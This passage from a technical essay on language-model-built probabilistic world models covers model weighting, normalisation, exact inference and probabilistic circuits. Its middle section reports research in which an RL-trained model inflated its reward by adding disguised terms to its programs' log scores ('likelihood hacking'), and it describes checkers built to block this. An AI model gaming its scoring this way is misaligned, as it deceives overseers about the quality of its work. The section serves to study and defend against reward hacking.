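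The weights also contain errors. The system runs MCMC on every program that compiles, but this doesn't produce the marginal likelihood, so Domke estimates a lower bound on it by another method. Stan, the language the programs are written in, introduces another error. If a program restricts a normally distributed variable to positive values, Stan doesn't rescale the distribution, so the program gets half the weight it should. A good program can therefore lose weight for reasons unrelated to the data, and an auditor who read only that program would have no reason to suspect the error.

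A more basic limit is that programs are weighted by how well they predict the observed data, but the question may be about something else. The two lawn models both make the grass wet on 25.92% of mornings, so they get the same weight from any record of wet and dry grass, although one puts P(rain | wet) at 0.694 and the other at 0.564. The combined answer therefore depends on how often the language model writes each one, and more data about the grass won't change that. The answer is 0.629 if the language model writes them equally often and 0.681 if it writes the first nine times out of ten.

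### Testing structures and asking for new ones

An experiment can separate models that passive observation can't, but only if the models predict different results for it. Both lawn models predict wet grass on 18.8% of mornings if the sprinkler is switched off for good. If the lawn is also sheltered whenever it rains, one model predicts wet grass on 1% of mornings and the other on 5%. Murphy (2026), in *Model Discovery Agent*, built a system that chooses experiments on this principle and asks a language model for new structures when the current ones predict badly.

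In one of its benchmarks, ChemBench, the agent has to find a formula that predicts the speed of a simulated chemical reaction from seven inputs, including temperature, acidity and the concentrations of several substances. The agent starts with nine textbook formulas and up to twelve more from the language model, whose only role is to propose the structure of formulas. Ordinary numerical code fits the constants in each formula to the data and weights the formulas by an approximate marginal likelihood, which penalises extra constants. The agent then picks the experiment on which the leading formulas disagree most, runs it, and compares the result with its prediction. If the fit is too poor, it shows the language model the data, the current formulas and their errors, and asks for six new candidates. These go through the same fitting and weighting, and the agent drops the formulas with the least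 weight.

The benchmark has 57 reactions. After three starting measurements and 22 experiments it chose itself, the agent predicted results under new conditions more accurately than the main baseline, which combines a language model with an evolutionary search for formulas. It also beat a language model that predicted results directly from the same data. The comparison covers only the 115 of Murphy's 171 attempted runs in which the baseline produced a usable result at every stage.

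Individual formulas better show what an auditor would see. After 15 experiments on an enzyme reaction with an inhibitor and a temperature effect, the agent's error was 0.033, within the pass mark of 0.05, and the baseline's was 0.750. But the agent's formula was the true one multiplied by three extra factors, for a second reactant, the product and the acidity, none of which affects this reaction. On another reaction, whose speed follows a power law, the agent chose a curve that levels off, and its error was 0.115, against 0.018 for the baseline. Murphy says the benchmarks test prediction, not whether the agent has found the true mechanism. Anyone who used the first formula to predict the effect of acidity would get a wrong answer, even though the formula passed its test.

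The agent also did better than its competitors on 30 simulated diabetes patients, where it had to discover hidden delays in the body's response to food and insulin, and on six simulated neurons. The neuron experiments show how much can depend on choices people make before the language model is involved. Using the same proposed structures and data, Murphy compared deterministic models with models in which the neuron's hidden channels open and close partly at random. For one neuron, the average error was 0.38 with randomness and 7.41 without.

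The predictive check is the most useful addition in this design because it can reveal that every candidate is wrong. The weights alone can't do this, since they always add up to one. A formula with a weight of 0.99 is far better than the others in the pool, but it may still be bad. *Bayesian Model Discovery with Language Models* (2026) describes a similar loop and notes the same limit, that the true family of models need not be in the pool. Murphy's check also has gaps. The agent tests new formulas on the data it has just fitted them to, which is easier than predicting a new result. A language model can also inflate its formula's weight by setting the allowed range of a constant after seeing the data. And the check only covers quantities the agent can measure, so it can't detect an error that affects only an answer the agent can't check.

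PoE-World, which Piriyakulkij and colleagues published in 2025, learns structure in smaller pieces. A language model takes a short stretch of video gameplay and writes many small programs, each for one regularity, such as a ball bouncing off a paddle. Each program gives probabilities for what happens next. The system raises these to learned powers, multiplies them together and rescales the results to sum to one. If one program gives 0.9 for the ball going up rather than down, another gives 0.6, and both powers are 1, the products are 0.54 for up and 0.04 for down, so the combined probability of up is 0.93. The system can delete a program whose power is near zero, because it has almost no effect. A planner that used these models played the Atari games Pong and Montezuma's Revenge, including new versions of their levels. Each program is short enough to read, but the prediction depends on all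 of them together and can be higher than any single program's, as in the example.

### What happens when a variable is missing

These designs differ most in who decides what the world model contains:

| Design | Who chooses the variables | Where the numbers come from | What it can answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| NET-VISA | Seismologists | Mostly events that analysts confirmed | Questions about seismic and acoustic events |
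| DeepProbLog | An engineer | Neural networks trained on examples | Questions that the written rules cover |
| Model Synthesis Architecture | A language model, for each question | The same language model | Almost any question in words |
| Large Language Bayes | A language model, about a thousand times per problem | The language model's starting assumptions, then data | Problems with a description and some data |
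| Model Discovery Agent | People at first, then a language model when predictions fail | Experiments | Questions about systems that allow experiments |

The designs that learn more of the structure can handle more questions, but the engine's guarantee covers only inference within a given model, not the choice of variables. Suppose a language model writes a program for the lawn that includes rain and wet grass but no sprinkler, and fits its probabilities to a long, accurate diary. The program learns that grass is wet on 9.9% of mornings without rain, whatever the reason, and it calculates P(rain | wet) as 0.694, which is exactly right. If we then learn that the sprinkler was on, the correct probability of rain drops to 0.2, because the sprinkler explains the wet grass. The program has no variable for the sprinkler, so it still returns 0.694, which is now wrong even though the inference within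 its model is exact.

A system that writes its program after reading the question would probably include the sprinkler here, because the question mentions it. This is the main advantage of writing programs on demand. It doesn't help when something important is missing from the question and the language model doesn't add it. Omissions are easier to notice with a fixed list of variables. For example, a user can't ask NET-VISA about an energy drink, because its model has no way to express the query. The Model Synthesis Architecture, by contrast, returns an answer as soon as it has a program that runs, even if the program leaves out something relevant.

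A builder can also combine the two approaches by letting a language model propose variables during development and having experts approve the list before the system answers any questions. The system would then have to refuse questions that need a variable outside the list. In exchange, the experts could look for missing variables once, with time to think, instead of repeating the search for every new program.

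## Preventing a learned program writer from inflating its score

In Domke's and Murphy's systems, a language model writes programs or formulas, which are then scored by their marginal likelihood, the probability they give to the actual data. Neither system trains the language model on those scores. An obvious next step is to train it on them with reinforcement learning, so that it learns to write better programs. Karwowski, Kaddar and colleagues (2026) tried this on a very small problem in *Likelihood hacking in probabilistic program synthesis*. The language model soon began *likelihood hacking*, their term for writing programs that get impossibly high scores but are not valid probability models.

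### The normalisation test

Suppose the data are three coin flips, so there are eight possible sequences. A valid model divides a total probability of 1 among them, so we can test a program by computing its marginal likelihood for each sequence and checking that the results add up to 1. We don't need to know how the coin really behaves. For continuous data, the sum becomes an integral.

A program that doesn't inflate its score might treat every value of p, the coin's probability of heads, as equally likely. The probability of three heads is then the average of p³ over all values of p, which is 1/4, and the probability of three tails is the same. Each of the six mixed sequences has probability 1/12. The probabilities of all eight sequences add up to 2 × 1/4 + 6 × 1/12 = 1.

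Engines usually work with the natural logarithm of these probabilities, so the honest program scores −1.39 on three heads and −2.48 on a mixed sequence. No valid program can score above 0 on coin flips, because that would mean a probability above 1. But most probabilistic programming languages let a programmer add any number to the log score. Adding 5 multiplies every likelihood by about 148, so the program scores +3.61 on three heads without predicting the flips any better. The table shows this change and three others.

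| Program | Three heads (or three tails) | Each mixed sequence | Sum over all eight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest program | 0.250 | 0.083 | 1 |
| Adds 5 to the log score | 37.1 | 12.4 | 148 |
| Adds 1 to the log score | 0.680 | 0.227 | 2.72 |
| Counts each flip twice | 0.143 | 0.010 | 0.34 |
| Reads each flip, then "predicts" it | 1 | 1 | 8 |

Counting the flips twice lowers the score here, so invalid programs don't always score higher. The program that adds 1 is harder to catch than the one that adds 5, because all its scores stay below 0 and a valid program could give three heads a probability of 0.68. The error shows only in the sum of its probabilities over all eight sequences. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) proves more generally that if a training record contains only a verifier's feedback, no monitor can use it to tell whether the answers the verifier accepted are correct, so developers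 need a separate check.

### Why an engine accepts an invalid program

The freedom to add terms has a good purpose. According to Stan's manual, a model needs to be specified only up to a constant that doesn't depend on the parameters, because that constant is often slow or impossible to compute. MCMC doesn't need the constant because it compares the relative probabilities of different states. Adding 5 to the log score therefore doesn't change the posterior for the coin's bias, so a user who ran only that program would get the right answer.

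An inflated score does harm when programs are compared by their scores. In the rain example from the previous section, the program that treats days as independent had 1/28 the weight of the one in which weather tends to persist, and the combined forecast was 0.77. If the first program added 5 to its log score, it would have about five times the weight of the second, and the forecast would fall to 0.44, even though the data were the same and the engine made no mistake in either calculation.

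Terms that depend on the unknowns also distort the posterior. One program from the experiment added −10 log(p + 0.000001), where p is the coin's probability of heads, and labelled the term "bias_prior". The term is close to zero when p is near 1 and very large when p is near 0. If p starts with a uniform distribution, an exact engine running this program would infer from three heads in a row that the coin lands heads less than once in a million flips.

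Part of the argument for trusting a fixed engine was a proof that, for every world model, it returns the probability the model implies. An invalid program doesn't define a joint distribution, so it implies no probability. The engine still carries out the program's instructions correctly, but the score it produces is meaningless. Reinforcement learning makes this more likely to matter because it searches for the highest-scoring input, whether or not that input is a valid model.

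### What the training runs produced

Karwowski and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model to write programs in PyMC, a probabilistic programming library for Python. At each training step, the model wrote 160 programs for each of five prompts. Each program's reward was its log marginal likelihood, estimated with a sampling method called sequential Monte Carlo and capped at +20. Training then made the model more likely to write the kinds of program that scored well. The researchers ran the training twice, for 29 and 28 steps.

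Every five steps, the researchers took between five and ten working programs and estimated the sum of the probabilities each assigned to all eight possible data sets. They counted a program as invalid if the sum fell outside roughly 0.95 to 1.05, a range that allows for sampling error. In both runs, one of the eight programs checked at step 5 was invalid. The highest rate in any other check was 12.5% in the first run and 20% in the second. The most extreme scores were between +7 and +20, which correspond to "probabilities" of about 1,100 and 485 million. Every program that scored above +3 had added a term to its own score.

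Some of these terms had names such as "regularisation" or "smoothness", and a reviewer who skimmed the code could easily take them for ordinary modelling choices. One gave a bonus of 10 when p was close to 0.5 and a penalty of 1,000 otherwise, so the posterior would show almost any coin as fair. Another added a constant of about 9.2, written as a formula.

The experiment shows that training can turn up these programs early, but it gives a much less certain estimate of how common they became. The rates of 12.5% and 20% came from small samples, one program out of eight and at most two out of ten. Across both runs, 106 of about 34,600 working programs (0.3%) scored above 0, and about 4% contained an added score term. In a larger set of audits, covering six runs without any safeguards, 11 of 961 programs failed the normalisation test. A rougher check flagged 11 of 1,400 programs from seven untrained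 language models. The two checks differ, and the seven models did not include the one the researchers trained, so these figures don't establish how much training raised the rate.

In a second experiment, a 7-billion-parameter model wrote Stan programs to predict a number y from another number X. One program added the square of each prediction error to its score, so worse predictions scored higher. It scored 1,841.57, while the average was −2.86. But the model did not learn to write such programs reliably. During training, it settled on a small set of ordinary programs, and the upward trend in hacking was small enough to be due to chance. Some prompts also included an example that counted the data twice, described as a "high-score pattern", so the model didn't have to think of unnormalised scoring by itself.

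### A language in which every program is valid

Checking all possible data sets works for three flips. Twenty flips would need more than a million separate estimates for each program. Karwowski and colleagues therefore designed a small language in which an invalid program can't be written. It has three restrictions:

1. A program must use each data point exactly once, by observing it under some distribution. Later lines can then use the value freely.
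2. A program can't add arbitrary terms to its score.
3. A program can't add two probability densities together to make a new one, because the total would be 2. It can still mix two distributions with weights that sum to 1.

The first restriction rules out counting a flip twice or reading it before predicting it, and the second rules out every bonus described above.

The proof that these restrictions are enough builds on the ordinary rule for multiplying probabilities. In the honest coin program, the first flip is heads with probability 1/2. After one head, the next is heads with probability 2/3, and after two heads the third is heads with probability 3/4. Multiplying these gives the 1/4 for three heads. The probabilities of all eight sequences sum to 1, which can be shown by working backward from the last flip. Whatever the first two flips were, the probabilities of heads and tails on the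 third add up to 1, so the third flip drops out of the sum. The second flip and then the first drop out for the same reason.

The full proof applies this reasoning to each way of building a program in the language. If the parts of a program are valid, then running them in sequence or choosing between them at random also produces a valid program. The theorem therefore covers every program a language model could write in this language, however hard the model has been trained to score well.

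Validity also makes the score worth optimising, because a valid program can raise its average log score on new data only by predicting that data better. This average equals a constant minus the program's *Kullback–Leibler divergence* from the true distribution, a measure of mismatch that is zero only when the two are identical. For three flips of a fair coin, the best possible average is −2.08, which a program gets by giving each sequence a probability of 1/8. The valid program that treats the coin's bias as unknown averages −2.21.

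*AutoStan* (Dürr, 2026) relies on a similar property. A coding agent repeatedly edits a Stan program and keeps changes that improve the program's score on data the agent can't see. Dürr writes that over- or under-confident predictions can't game this score, which is true for valid programs. But the agent's program outputs the probabilities used to compute the score, so an invalid program could output any numbers. Dürr did not train the agent on its scores, which makes deliberate-looking exploits less likely.

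### SafePyMC and SafeStan

Karwowski and colleagues wrote two checkers that apply these restrictions to existing software. SafePyMC inspects a compiled PyMC model before inference starts. It rejects any model that adds a free term to the score, defines its own unrestricted density or doesn't connect its observations to the supplied data. In a small test, it rejected all 20 known exploits and accepted one honest program. In a set of 37,339 generated programs, 116 had positive scores, and SafePyMC rejected all 116.

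Those results provide little evidence about exploits that don't raise the score above 0, and one accepted program is too small a sample to show how often SafePyMC rejects honest ones. SafePyMC also can't offer a complete guarantee, because Python code can change a model's internals while it runs.

Stan has a more limited syntax, so a checker can establish more by reading the program. SafeStan forbids Stan's "target +=" statement, which can add any expression to the log score. A developer names the variables the program must predict, and SafeStan requires the program to observe each exactly once before using it for anything else. The researchers intend every program that passes SafeStan's full compiler check to be a valid model, but their theorem covers only the small mathematical language, which uses exact real numbers and has no recursion. SafeStan is a prototype and can't prevent numerical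 overflow or a bug in the engine.

The test of SafeStan during training used a lightweight version of the checker, without the full compiler check. Over 12 training steps, the language model wrote 4,800 PyMC programs, and software translated the working ones into Stan. The checker penalised three programs for breaking the rules. A simpler text filter penalised another five because their comments mentioned PyMC's function for adding score terms, although comments don't affect what a program does.

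In a separate run, a language model (GPT-5.2) judged each program instead. It labelled 5 of 9,203 programs as hacking, and 3 of those labels had high enough confidence to trigger a penalty.

In later audits, the researchers found no invalid programs among 638 from runs with one of these safeguards, compared with the 11 out of 961 from runs without them. If the safeguards made no difference and the programs were independent, the chance that all 11 would come from the unprotected runs would be about 0.4%. But only 218 of the 638 came from the SafeStan run, and on the same assumptions, that run alone would have no invalid programs by chance about one time in ten. These results support but do not establish the claim in the paper's abstract that SafeStan "suppresses" hacking under optimisation. The proof is a stronger reason to use the restrictions than the training runs are.

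### How much the restrictions exclude

The restrictions also block some legitimate code. To measure this, Karwowski and colleagues collected 1,163 existing Stan models and asked a language model to translate each one into SafeStan. They then ran the originals and the translations to confirm that the results matched.

| Result | Models | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Usable without changes | 315 | 27% |
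| Usable after small mechanical changes | 406 | 35% |
| Not usable without larger changes | 442 | 38% |

Overall, 62% of the models were usable, ranging from 49% to 88% depending on the collection. The most common obstacle, found in 164 models, was an *improper prior*, a starting distribution that doesn't sum to 1, such as one that treats every real number as equally likely. Excluding these models matters little here, because a model with an improper prior has no valid marginal likelihood to compare. A programmer can usually replace the prior with a very wide proper one. Another 40 models mixed several distributions by hand, which SafeStan could support with a built-in command. The researchers project that fixing both problems would raise the usable share to 79.5%.

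The remaining fifth includes models that matter for a general-purpose world model, such as those that sum over hidden states in a time series or estimate survival times when some patients are still alive. Each would need a new built-in command and a proof that the command preserves validity. A builder could reasonably accept these limits for programs written by a trained language model and let trusted experts keep using ordinary Stan.

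### Valid programs that are wrong

The theorem guarantees that a program is a probability model but not that it is a good one. A program that fixes the coin's bias at 0.99 passes the normalisation test. So does the lawn model with 0.05 in place of 0.01, since its eight cells still add up to 1.

In *Calibration, Not Compilation*, Xu, Zeng and colleagues (2026) measured how often language models make mistakes of this kind without pressure to cheat. They gave nine language models neutral descriptions of nine kinds of statistical task and compared the resulting programs with known correct ones. Depending on the model, between 15% and 47% of the working programs were statistically wrong. A typical mistake was to use a Poisson distribution for counts that vary more than it allows. Ordinary software tests, which checked that a program ran and returned finite numbers of the right shape, caught none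 of these mistakes. The Poisson program would also pass the normalisation test, because a Poisson distribution sums to 1 whether or not it fits the data.

Finding these errors requires comparing the program with real data. One method is to simulate data from the fitted program and check whether features such as the spread or the number of zeros match the real data. Xu and colleagues planted errors in 200 test cases, and a set of checks that included this one found 62% of them, with false alarms on 2% of correct programs. Adding a comparison with a small library of standard models raised the detection rate to 78%.

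Telling a language model that its program passed a weak test can make the model less likely to fix the program. When Xu and colleagues asked language models to repair faulty programs, the models fixed 36% with no specific feedback, 27% after a message that all the software tests had passed, and 46% after a description of how the program failed to fit the data. A builder who uses SafeStan in a similar loop should therefore avoid presenting a pass as evidence that the program is right.

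Xu and colleagues point out that comparison with data also can't distinguish between two programs that assume different causes but make the same predictions, such as the two lawn models that make the grass wet equally often. Training a language model on marginal likelihood therefore doesn't favor the true program, even if every program the model writes passes SafeStan.

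## Exact inference and the size of model it can handle

Exact inference computes answers from a valid world model with no error beyond rounding, on every query it finishes. Adding up every cell works for the lawn table, but a model with 100 yes-or-no variables has about 10³⁰ combinations, too many for any computer to list. For a model that large, an exact engine has to reach the same total with far less arithmetic, which isn't always possible.

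### Eliminating variables one at a time

*Variable elimination* sums over one variable, keeps the result as a small table and drops the variable from the calculation. To find P(rain | wet), an engine can start by summing over the sprinkler. If it rained, the probability of wet grass is 0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.9. If it didn't, the probability is 0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.099. The engine multiplies these two numbers by the probabilities of rain and no rain, which gives 0.18 and 0.0792. The answer is 0.18 / (0.18 + 0.0792) = 0.694, the same as before.

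This saves almost no computation with three variables but a great deal in a long chain. Suppose each day's weather depends only on the weather the day before. A 30-day month has about a billion possible sequences of wet and dry days, but an engine can forecast the last day by computing the probability of rain on day 2, then day 3 and so on, with four multiplications per day.

The order in which an engine eliminates variables doesn't change the answer, but it can greatly affect the size of the tables the engine has to build. For example, if a disease has 30 yes-or-no symptoms that depend only on the disease, an engine that sums over the symptoms first never needs a table with more than four entries. If it sums over the disease first, it has to build a table of every combination of symptoms, which has about a billion entries.

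*Treewidth* measures how large the tables must get under the best elimination order. It is defined on a graph with a dot for each variable and a line between any two variables that share a probability table. When the engine eliminates a variable, it creates a new table that links the variable's remaining neighbours, so the graph gains lines between all of them. The width of an order is the largest number of neighbours any variable has when the engine eliminates it, and treewidth is the smallest width of any order. It is 1 for the weather chain and 2 for the lawn. For n yes-or-no variables and treewidth w, the largest table under the best order has 2^(w+1) entries, and the total work is at most roughly n times that.

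Treewidth grows quickly in a square grid, such as the pixels of a black-and-white image. If each variable shares a table with each of its immediate neighbours, the treewidth equals the length of a side. A 20 by 20 grid needs tables with 2²¹ entries, about 2 million, which a laptop can handle easily. A 40 by 40 grid has four times as many variables, but it needs tables with 2⁴¹ entries, about 2 trillion, which take up 18 terabytes at eight bytes per entry.

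Finding the treewidth of a large model is a hard problem. As Saad, Rinard and Mansinghka (2020) point out in *SPPL*, this means there is no general way to check whether even a simple program will need little computation. An engine can still pick a reasonable elimination order, count the table entries required and reject a query that needs too many. Its failures are then easy to notice because it gives no answer, while a sampler that stops too early can give a wrong answer that looks like any other.

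### What the hardness results rule out

For some models, exact inference takes too much computation in any order. Cooper (1990) proved in *The computational complexity of probabilistic inference using Bayesian belief networks* that exact inference is *NP-hard*. A fast method for it would also solve a large class of puzzles and scheduling problems that nobody knows how to solve quickly.

In 1996 Dan Roth showed that exact inference is as hard as counting all the solutions to a set of logical rules. Computer scientists call problems this hard *#P-hard* and believe they are harder than finding one solution. For example, suppose we flip three fair coins, A, B and C, and count the result as a success if it meets three rules: A or B is heads, A is tails or C is heads, and B or C is tails. Two of the eight possible results meet all three, so the probability of success is 0.25. An engine that computes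 this probability has also counted the solutions. With hundreds of coins, the rules can describe a school timetable, and the probability is above zero only if a workable timetable exists.

Dagum and Luby (1993), in *Approximating probabilistic inference in Bayesian belief networks is NP-hard*, proved that approximate inference with a guaranteed error bound is hard too. According to artint.info's *9.4 Probabilistic Inference*, this applies to any guaranteed absolute error below 0.5. If NP-hard problems have no fast solution, no fast engine can guarantee, for every network, that it will distinguish a posterior near 0 from one near 1.

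The difficulty in that result comes from the evidence. Without evidence, simple simulation gives a good estimate for a network of any size. But if the query conditions on a success in the timetable puzzle, almost every simulation is useless. Dagum and Luby (1997), in *An Optimal Approximation Algorithm for Bayesian-Inference*, noted that the hardness result covers networks that can contain probabilities arbitrarily close to 0, and gave a faster sampling method for networks without them. That method doesn't cover logical rules such as DeepProbLog's rule for adding digits, because their probabilities are all 0 or 1.

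These results concern worst cases, so they don't show that any particular world model is hard, and many large models are easy. But they limit the argument for trusting a fixed engine, which relied on a proof covering every world model and every query. An exact engine can have such a proof, but it applies only to queries the engine finishes. A fast approximate engine can't guarantee accuracy on every model and query unless problems believed to be hard can be solved efficiently. The builder therefore has to know something about the structure of the models the engine will run on.

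### Compiling a program into a diagram

An engine that has to answer many queries from one model can do most of the computation in advance through *knowledge compilation*, which translates the model into a form that can be queried quickly. *Scaling Exact Inference for Discrete Probabilistic Programs* (Holtzen, Van den Broeck and Millstein, 2020) introduces Dice, a language that does this for programs whose variables have a finite number of possible values.

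Dice treats every random choice as a coin flip and finds the combinations of flips that produce each result. The lawn program needs four flips: one for rain (0.2), one for the sprinkler (0.1), one for whether rain or the sprinkler wets the grass (0.9) and one for dew (0.01). The diagram for wet grass starts at the rain flip. If it rained, the result depends on the 0.9 flip. If it didn't, the diagram moves to the sprinkler flip, then to the same 0.9 flip if the sprinkler ran or to the dew flip if it didn't.

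Dice then works backwards through the diagram. The sprinkler flip gets 0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.099, and the rain flip gets 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.099 = 0.2592, the probability of wet grass. This takes four nodes instead of 16 combinations of flips. For P(rain | wet), Dice also computes the probability of rain and wet grass together, 0.18, and divides it by 0.2592.

The shape of the diagram depends on the program's logic, not its probabilities. If further training raises the probability of the sprinkler from 0.1 to 0.5, the same diagram gives 0.544 for wet grass and 0.331 for P(rain | wet). This is convenient for a learned world model whose probabilities change more often than its structure. Holtzen and colleagues proved that, for every Dice program, the compilation method gives exactly the probability that the program defines.

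Compilation can succeed even when treewidth is high. Suppose 30 independent causes can wet the grass. A full table for the grass would need a row for each of about a billion combinations, and the treewidth is 30. But if the grass is wet with probability 0.9 when at least one cause is present and 0.01 when none is, the compiled diagram can test the causes one by one, with only one node for each.

Holtzen and colleagues tested Dice on Bayesian networks that researchers had used for real problems. The table shows five of them and includes times on the larger task for Ace, a specialised solver for such networks.

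| Network | Possible executions of the program | Dice, one variable | Dice, all variables | Ace, all variables |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 10³⁶ | 0.03 s | 0.16 s | 0.42 s |
| Hepar2 | 10⁶⁹ | 0.05 s | 0.16 s | 0.50 s |
| Water | 10⁵⁴ | 2.6 s | 3.3 s | 0.6 s |
| Pigs | 10⁴⁹² | 0.07 s | 11 s | 1.0 s |
| Munin | 10¹⁶²² | 1.9 s | 67 min | 3.5 s |

Munin, a network for diagnosing nerve and muscle disorders, has about 810,000 parameters. PSI, an exact engine that manipulates symbolic formulas, could not compute even one variable's probability within two hours on any of these five networks. Size alone is a poor guide to running time. The engine Dice computed a single variable's probability much faster on Pigs than on Water, although Pigs has vastly more possible executions. The engine's encoding also matters, since Ace and Dice solve the same problem on Munin with running times that differ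 by a factor of more than 1,000.

Dice needs a finite logical formula, which rules out continuous variables, such as temperature, and counts with no upper limit (*Multi-Language Probabilistic Programming*, 2025). A newer system, *noDice* (2026), extends the method to programs with *nondeterminism*, meaning choices with no probabilities attached, but it is also for discrete programs.

SPPL, the language that Saad and colleagues designed, handles many continuous variables. It translates a program into nested sums and products of simple distributions. To keep the result finite, SPPL forbids loops without a fixed limit, numerical formulas that combine several random variables, and distributions whose parameters could take infinitely many values. An SPPL program therefore can't contain a neural network or model a coin whose unknown bias could be any number from 0 to 1.

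Within those limits, SPPL is fast. On 15 tests of whether a decision tree treated job applicants fairly, it took between 0.01 and 0.12 seconds per test. Two existing tools took between about 1 and 264 seconds, and one of them failed to finish one test. SPPL's running time depends on the form of the query, not on the observed data, so it is easier to predict. On a model of a clinical trial, PSI took from 3 to 470 seconds depending on the data, while SPPL took about 13 seconds each time.

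Exact inference has its clearest advantage over sampling when events are rare, and many questions about serious harm concern rare events. Saad and colleagues computed several rare-event probabilities exactly in under 2 milliseconds each. One was about 3 in 100 million, so a sampler that draws until the event occurs needs about 33 million draws on average. The sampler in their comparison had not converged for that event by the end of its allotted time.

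### Random variables inside generated code

Hardness results also affect systems that use language models to write programs, such as the one described in *Probabilistic Programs of Thought* (Garg, Israel and colleagues, 2026). A language model writes text in small pieces called tokens and computes a probability for every possible next token. Usually the system picks one token and discards the other probabilities. This system keeps them for the digits and operators in a Python program, so those tokens become random variables.

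In one example, the task is to add the smallest positive even number to the smallest prime, and the language model wrongly writes "0 + 2". Replacing the 0 with a newly drawn digit can produce the correct "2 + 2" without running the language model again. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, five such variants per program raised a 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy from 82.7% to 84.8%, with almost no extra running time.

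The system changes only parts that fit in a single token, because computing the probabilities for longer parts is #P-hard. It also draws samples instead of computing exact answers, and it assumes that changing a digit wouldn't have changed the text that follows. For someone building world models, it is mainly a way to get more candidate programs with little compute. The probabilities describe what the language model might write, not how the world works. The reported accuracy also depends on a verifier that picks out correct answers, which isn't available for questions whose answers can't be checked.

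### Training a model that is already a circuit

Compiling an existing program may produce a diagram that is too large to use. A developer can avoid that risk by training a *probabilistic circuit*, a model that consists of sums and products from the outset. The bottom nodes are simple distributions over single variables. Product nodes multiply their inputs, and sum nodes take weighted averages.

The lawn model fits in a circuit with one sum and three branches. The first branch has weight 0.2 and covers rainy mornings, when the sprinkler has a 0.1 chance of being on and the grass has a 0.9 chance of being wet. The second has weight 0.08 and covers mornings with only the sprinkler. The third has weight 0.72 and covers mornings with neither. To find the probability of wet grass, the engine sets every rain and sprinkler term to 1 and evaluates the circuit once: 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.08 × 0.9 + 0.72 ×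 0.01 = 0.2592.

This shortcut works only if the circuit meets certain conditions, and each set of conditions makes different queries cheap:

| Conditions | Meaning | What becomes cheap |
|---|---|---|
| Smooth and decomposable | All branches of a sum cover the same variables; branches of a product share none | The probability of any set of values, with or without evidence |
| Also deterministic | For any complete combination of values, at most one branch of each sum is above zero | The single most probable complete combination |
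| Smooth and structured-decomposable | All products divide the variables according to one fixed plan | Multiplying two circuits that use the same plan |

The lawn circuit meets all of them. Given wet grass, the most probable combinations in its three branches have probabilities 0.162, 0.072 and 0.0072, so the most probable explanation is rain without the sprinkler. In a circuit that isn't deterministic, several branches can contribute to the probability of the same combination, so comparing the branches separately could pick the wrong combination.

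*Probabilistic Circuits as Reasoning Machines in Artificial Intelligence (Part I)* (2026) describes inference in probabilistic circuits as exact and polynomial in the size of the circuit, but the circuit itself can be very large. *On the Hardness of Approximating Distributions with Probabilistic Circuits* (Leland and Choi, 2025) proved that some distributions have a compact decomposable circuit but need an exponentially larger one if it must also be deterministic, even when a small error in the distribution is allowed.

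Recent work has made trained circuits much larger. In *Scaling Probabilistic Circuits via Monarch Matrices*, Zhang, Dang and colleagues (2025) replaced the large tables of weights in a circuit with products of smaller ones. For a circuit with about 262,000 hidden states, this cut training memory from 288 to 65 gigabytes. Their largest text model had 524,288 hidden states, 16 times as many as the largest ordinary version they could train. The table compares the new circuits with earlier ones and with diffusion models, a type of neural network that doesn't answer exact queries efficiently. Lower scores are better.

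| Test | Best earlier circuit | New circuit | Best diffusion model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text8, bits per character | 1.69 | 1.57 | At most 1.47 |
| One Billion Word, perplexity | 321 | 190 | At most 40 |
| Small ImageNet images (64 × 64), bits per colour value | 5.05 | 4.33 | 3.40 |

A perplexity of 190 means the model is about as uncertain at each step as if it were choosing among 190 equally likely tokens. The new circuits are a clear improvement, but they still fit the data noticeably worse than the neural models. They are also harder to read than the lawn example suggests. An auditor can verify the arithmetic exactly, but nobody assigned a meaning to any of the half a million hidden states.

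### Exact answers from a less accurate model

*The Expressivity Boundary of Probabilistic Circuits* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) examines why circuits predict language worse than Transformers, the networks behind large language models. One reason is that a circuit predicts the next token by taking a weighted average of a limited set of distributions, which makes it hard to assign a very high probability to the right token. A Transformer instead computes a score for each token and converts the scores to probabilities. When the researchers changed a simple circuit to produce its output this way, it did about as well as a small Transformer on one set of news text. However, the change removes the weighted averages that allow exact queries to be computed efficiently.

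The other reason is that most circuits fix in advance how their variables are grouped. Zhao and colleagues made two artificial datasets, one in which tokens depended on nearby tokens and one in which they depended on distant ones, and trained circuits with a grouping designed for each. Inference was exact with either grouping. A circuit with the matching grouping did nearly as well as a Transformer, but with the wrong one, the typical probability it gave to the correct token was about 23 times lower.

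Circuits can combine several groupings. Combining them helped on artificial data that mixed both patterns but made no measurable difference on the news text. Training such circuits well remains an open problem.

Better training can't always remove this limitation. Leland and Choi proved that it is NP-hard to approximate an arbitrary distribution with any model whose marginals can be computed efficiently, even if each event's probability may be off by some fixed amount below 0.25. They also showed that a model that fits closely overall can still be badly wrong about rare events. A circuit within 0.001 of the right probability on every event could give 0.001 for an event whose true probability is one in a million.

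Simplifying a model by hand has the same effect. To put the coin with unknown bias into SPPL, a programmer can split the range from 0 to 1 into ten equal intervals and use the midpoint of each. After three heads in a row, the probability that the bias is above 0.7 is 0.761 in the simplified model and 0.760 in the original. Inference is exact in both models, but after 700 heads in 1,000 flips, the original gives about 0.49 and the simplified version gives 0.32. The only plausible biases left in the simplified version are 0.65 and 0.75, and the data fit 0.65 slightly better.

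Accepting model error to avoid inference error can still be worthwhile, but only if the restricted model fits well on the questions that matter. The simplified coin model gives the same answer every time, and its designer can find the fault by trying 20 intervals instead of ten.

A builder can use different inference methods for different parts of a model. The system in *Multi-Language Probabilistic Programming* uses exact inference for the discrete parts of a program and sampling for the continuous parts. This reduces sampling, but any answer that depends on the sampled part is still approximate. *Challenges, Opportunities, and Misconceptions in Neurosymbolic AI* (2026) recommends choosing algorithms to suit the problem and measuring how they scale, instead of rejecting the whole approach because exact inference can be intractable.

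## Sampling, trained networks and combinations of the two

An engine has to approximate when its model is too large to sum exactly, or when some unknowns can take any value in a range. It can run a sampler for each query, or developers can train a network beforehand and use its output as the answer. The two can also be combined: a network can generate candidate answers for a fixed rule to correct. All three methods can give a wrong answer even when the world model is correct, and they differ in what a user can do about the error.

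### The Metropolis-Hastings rule

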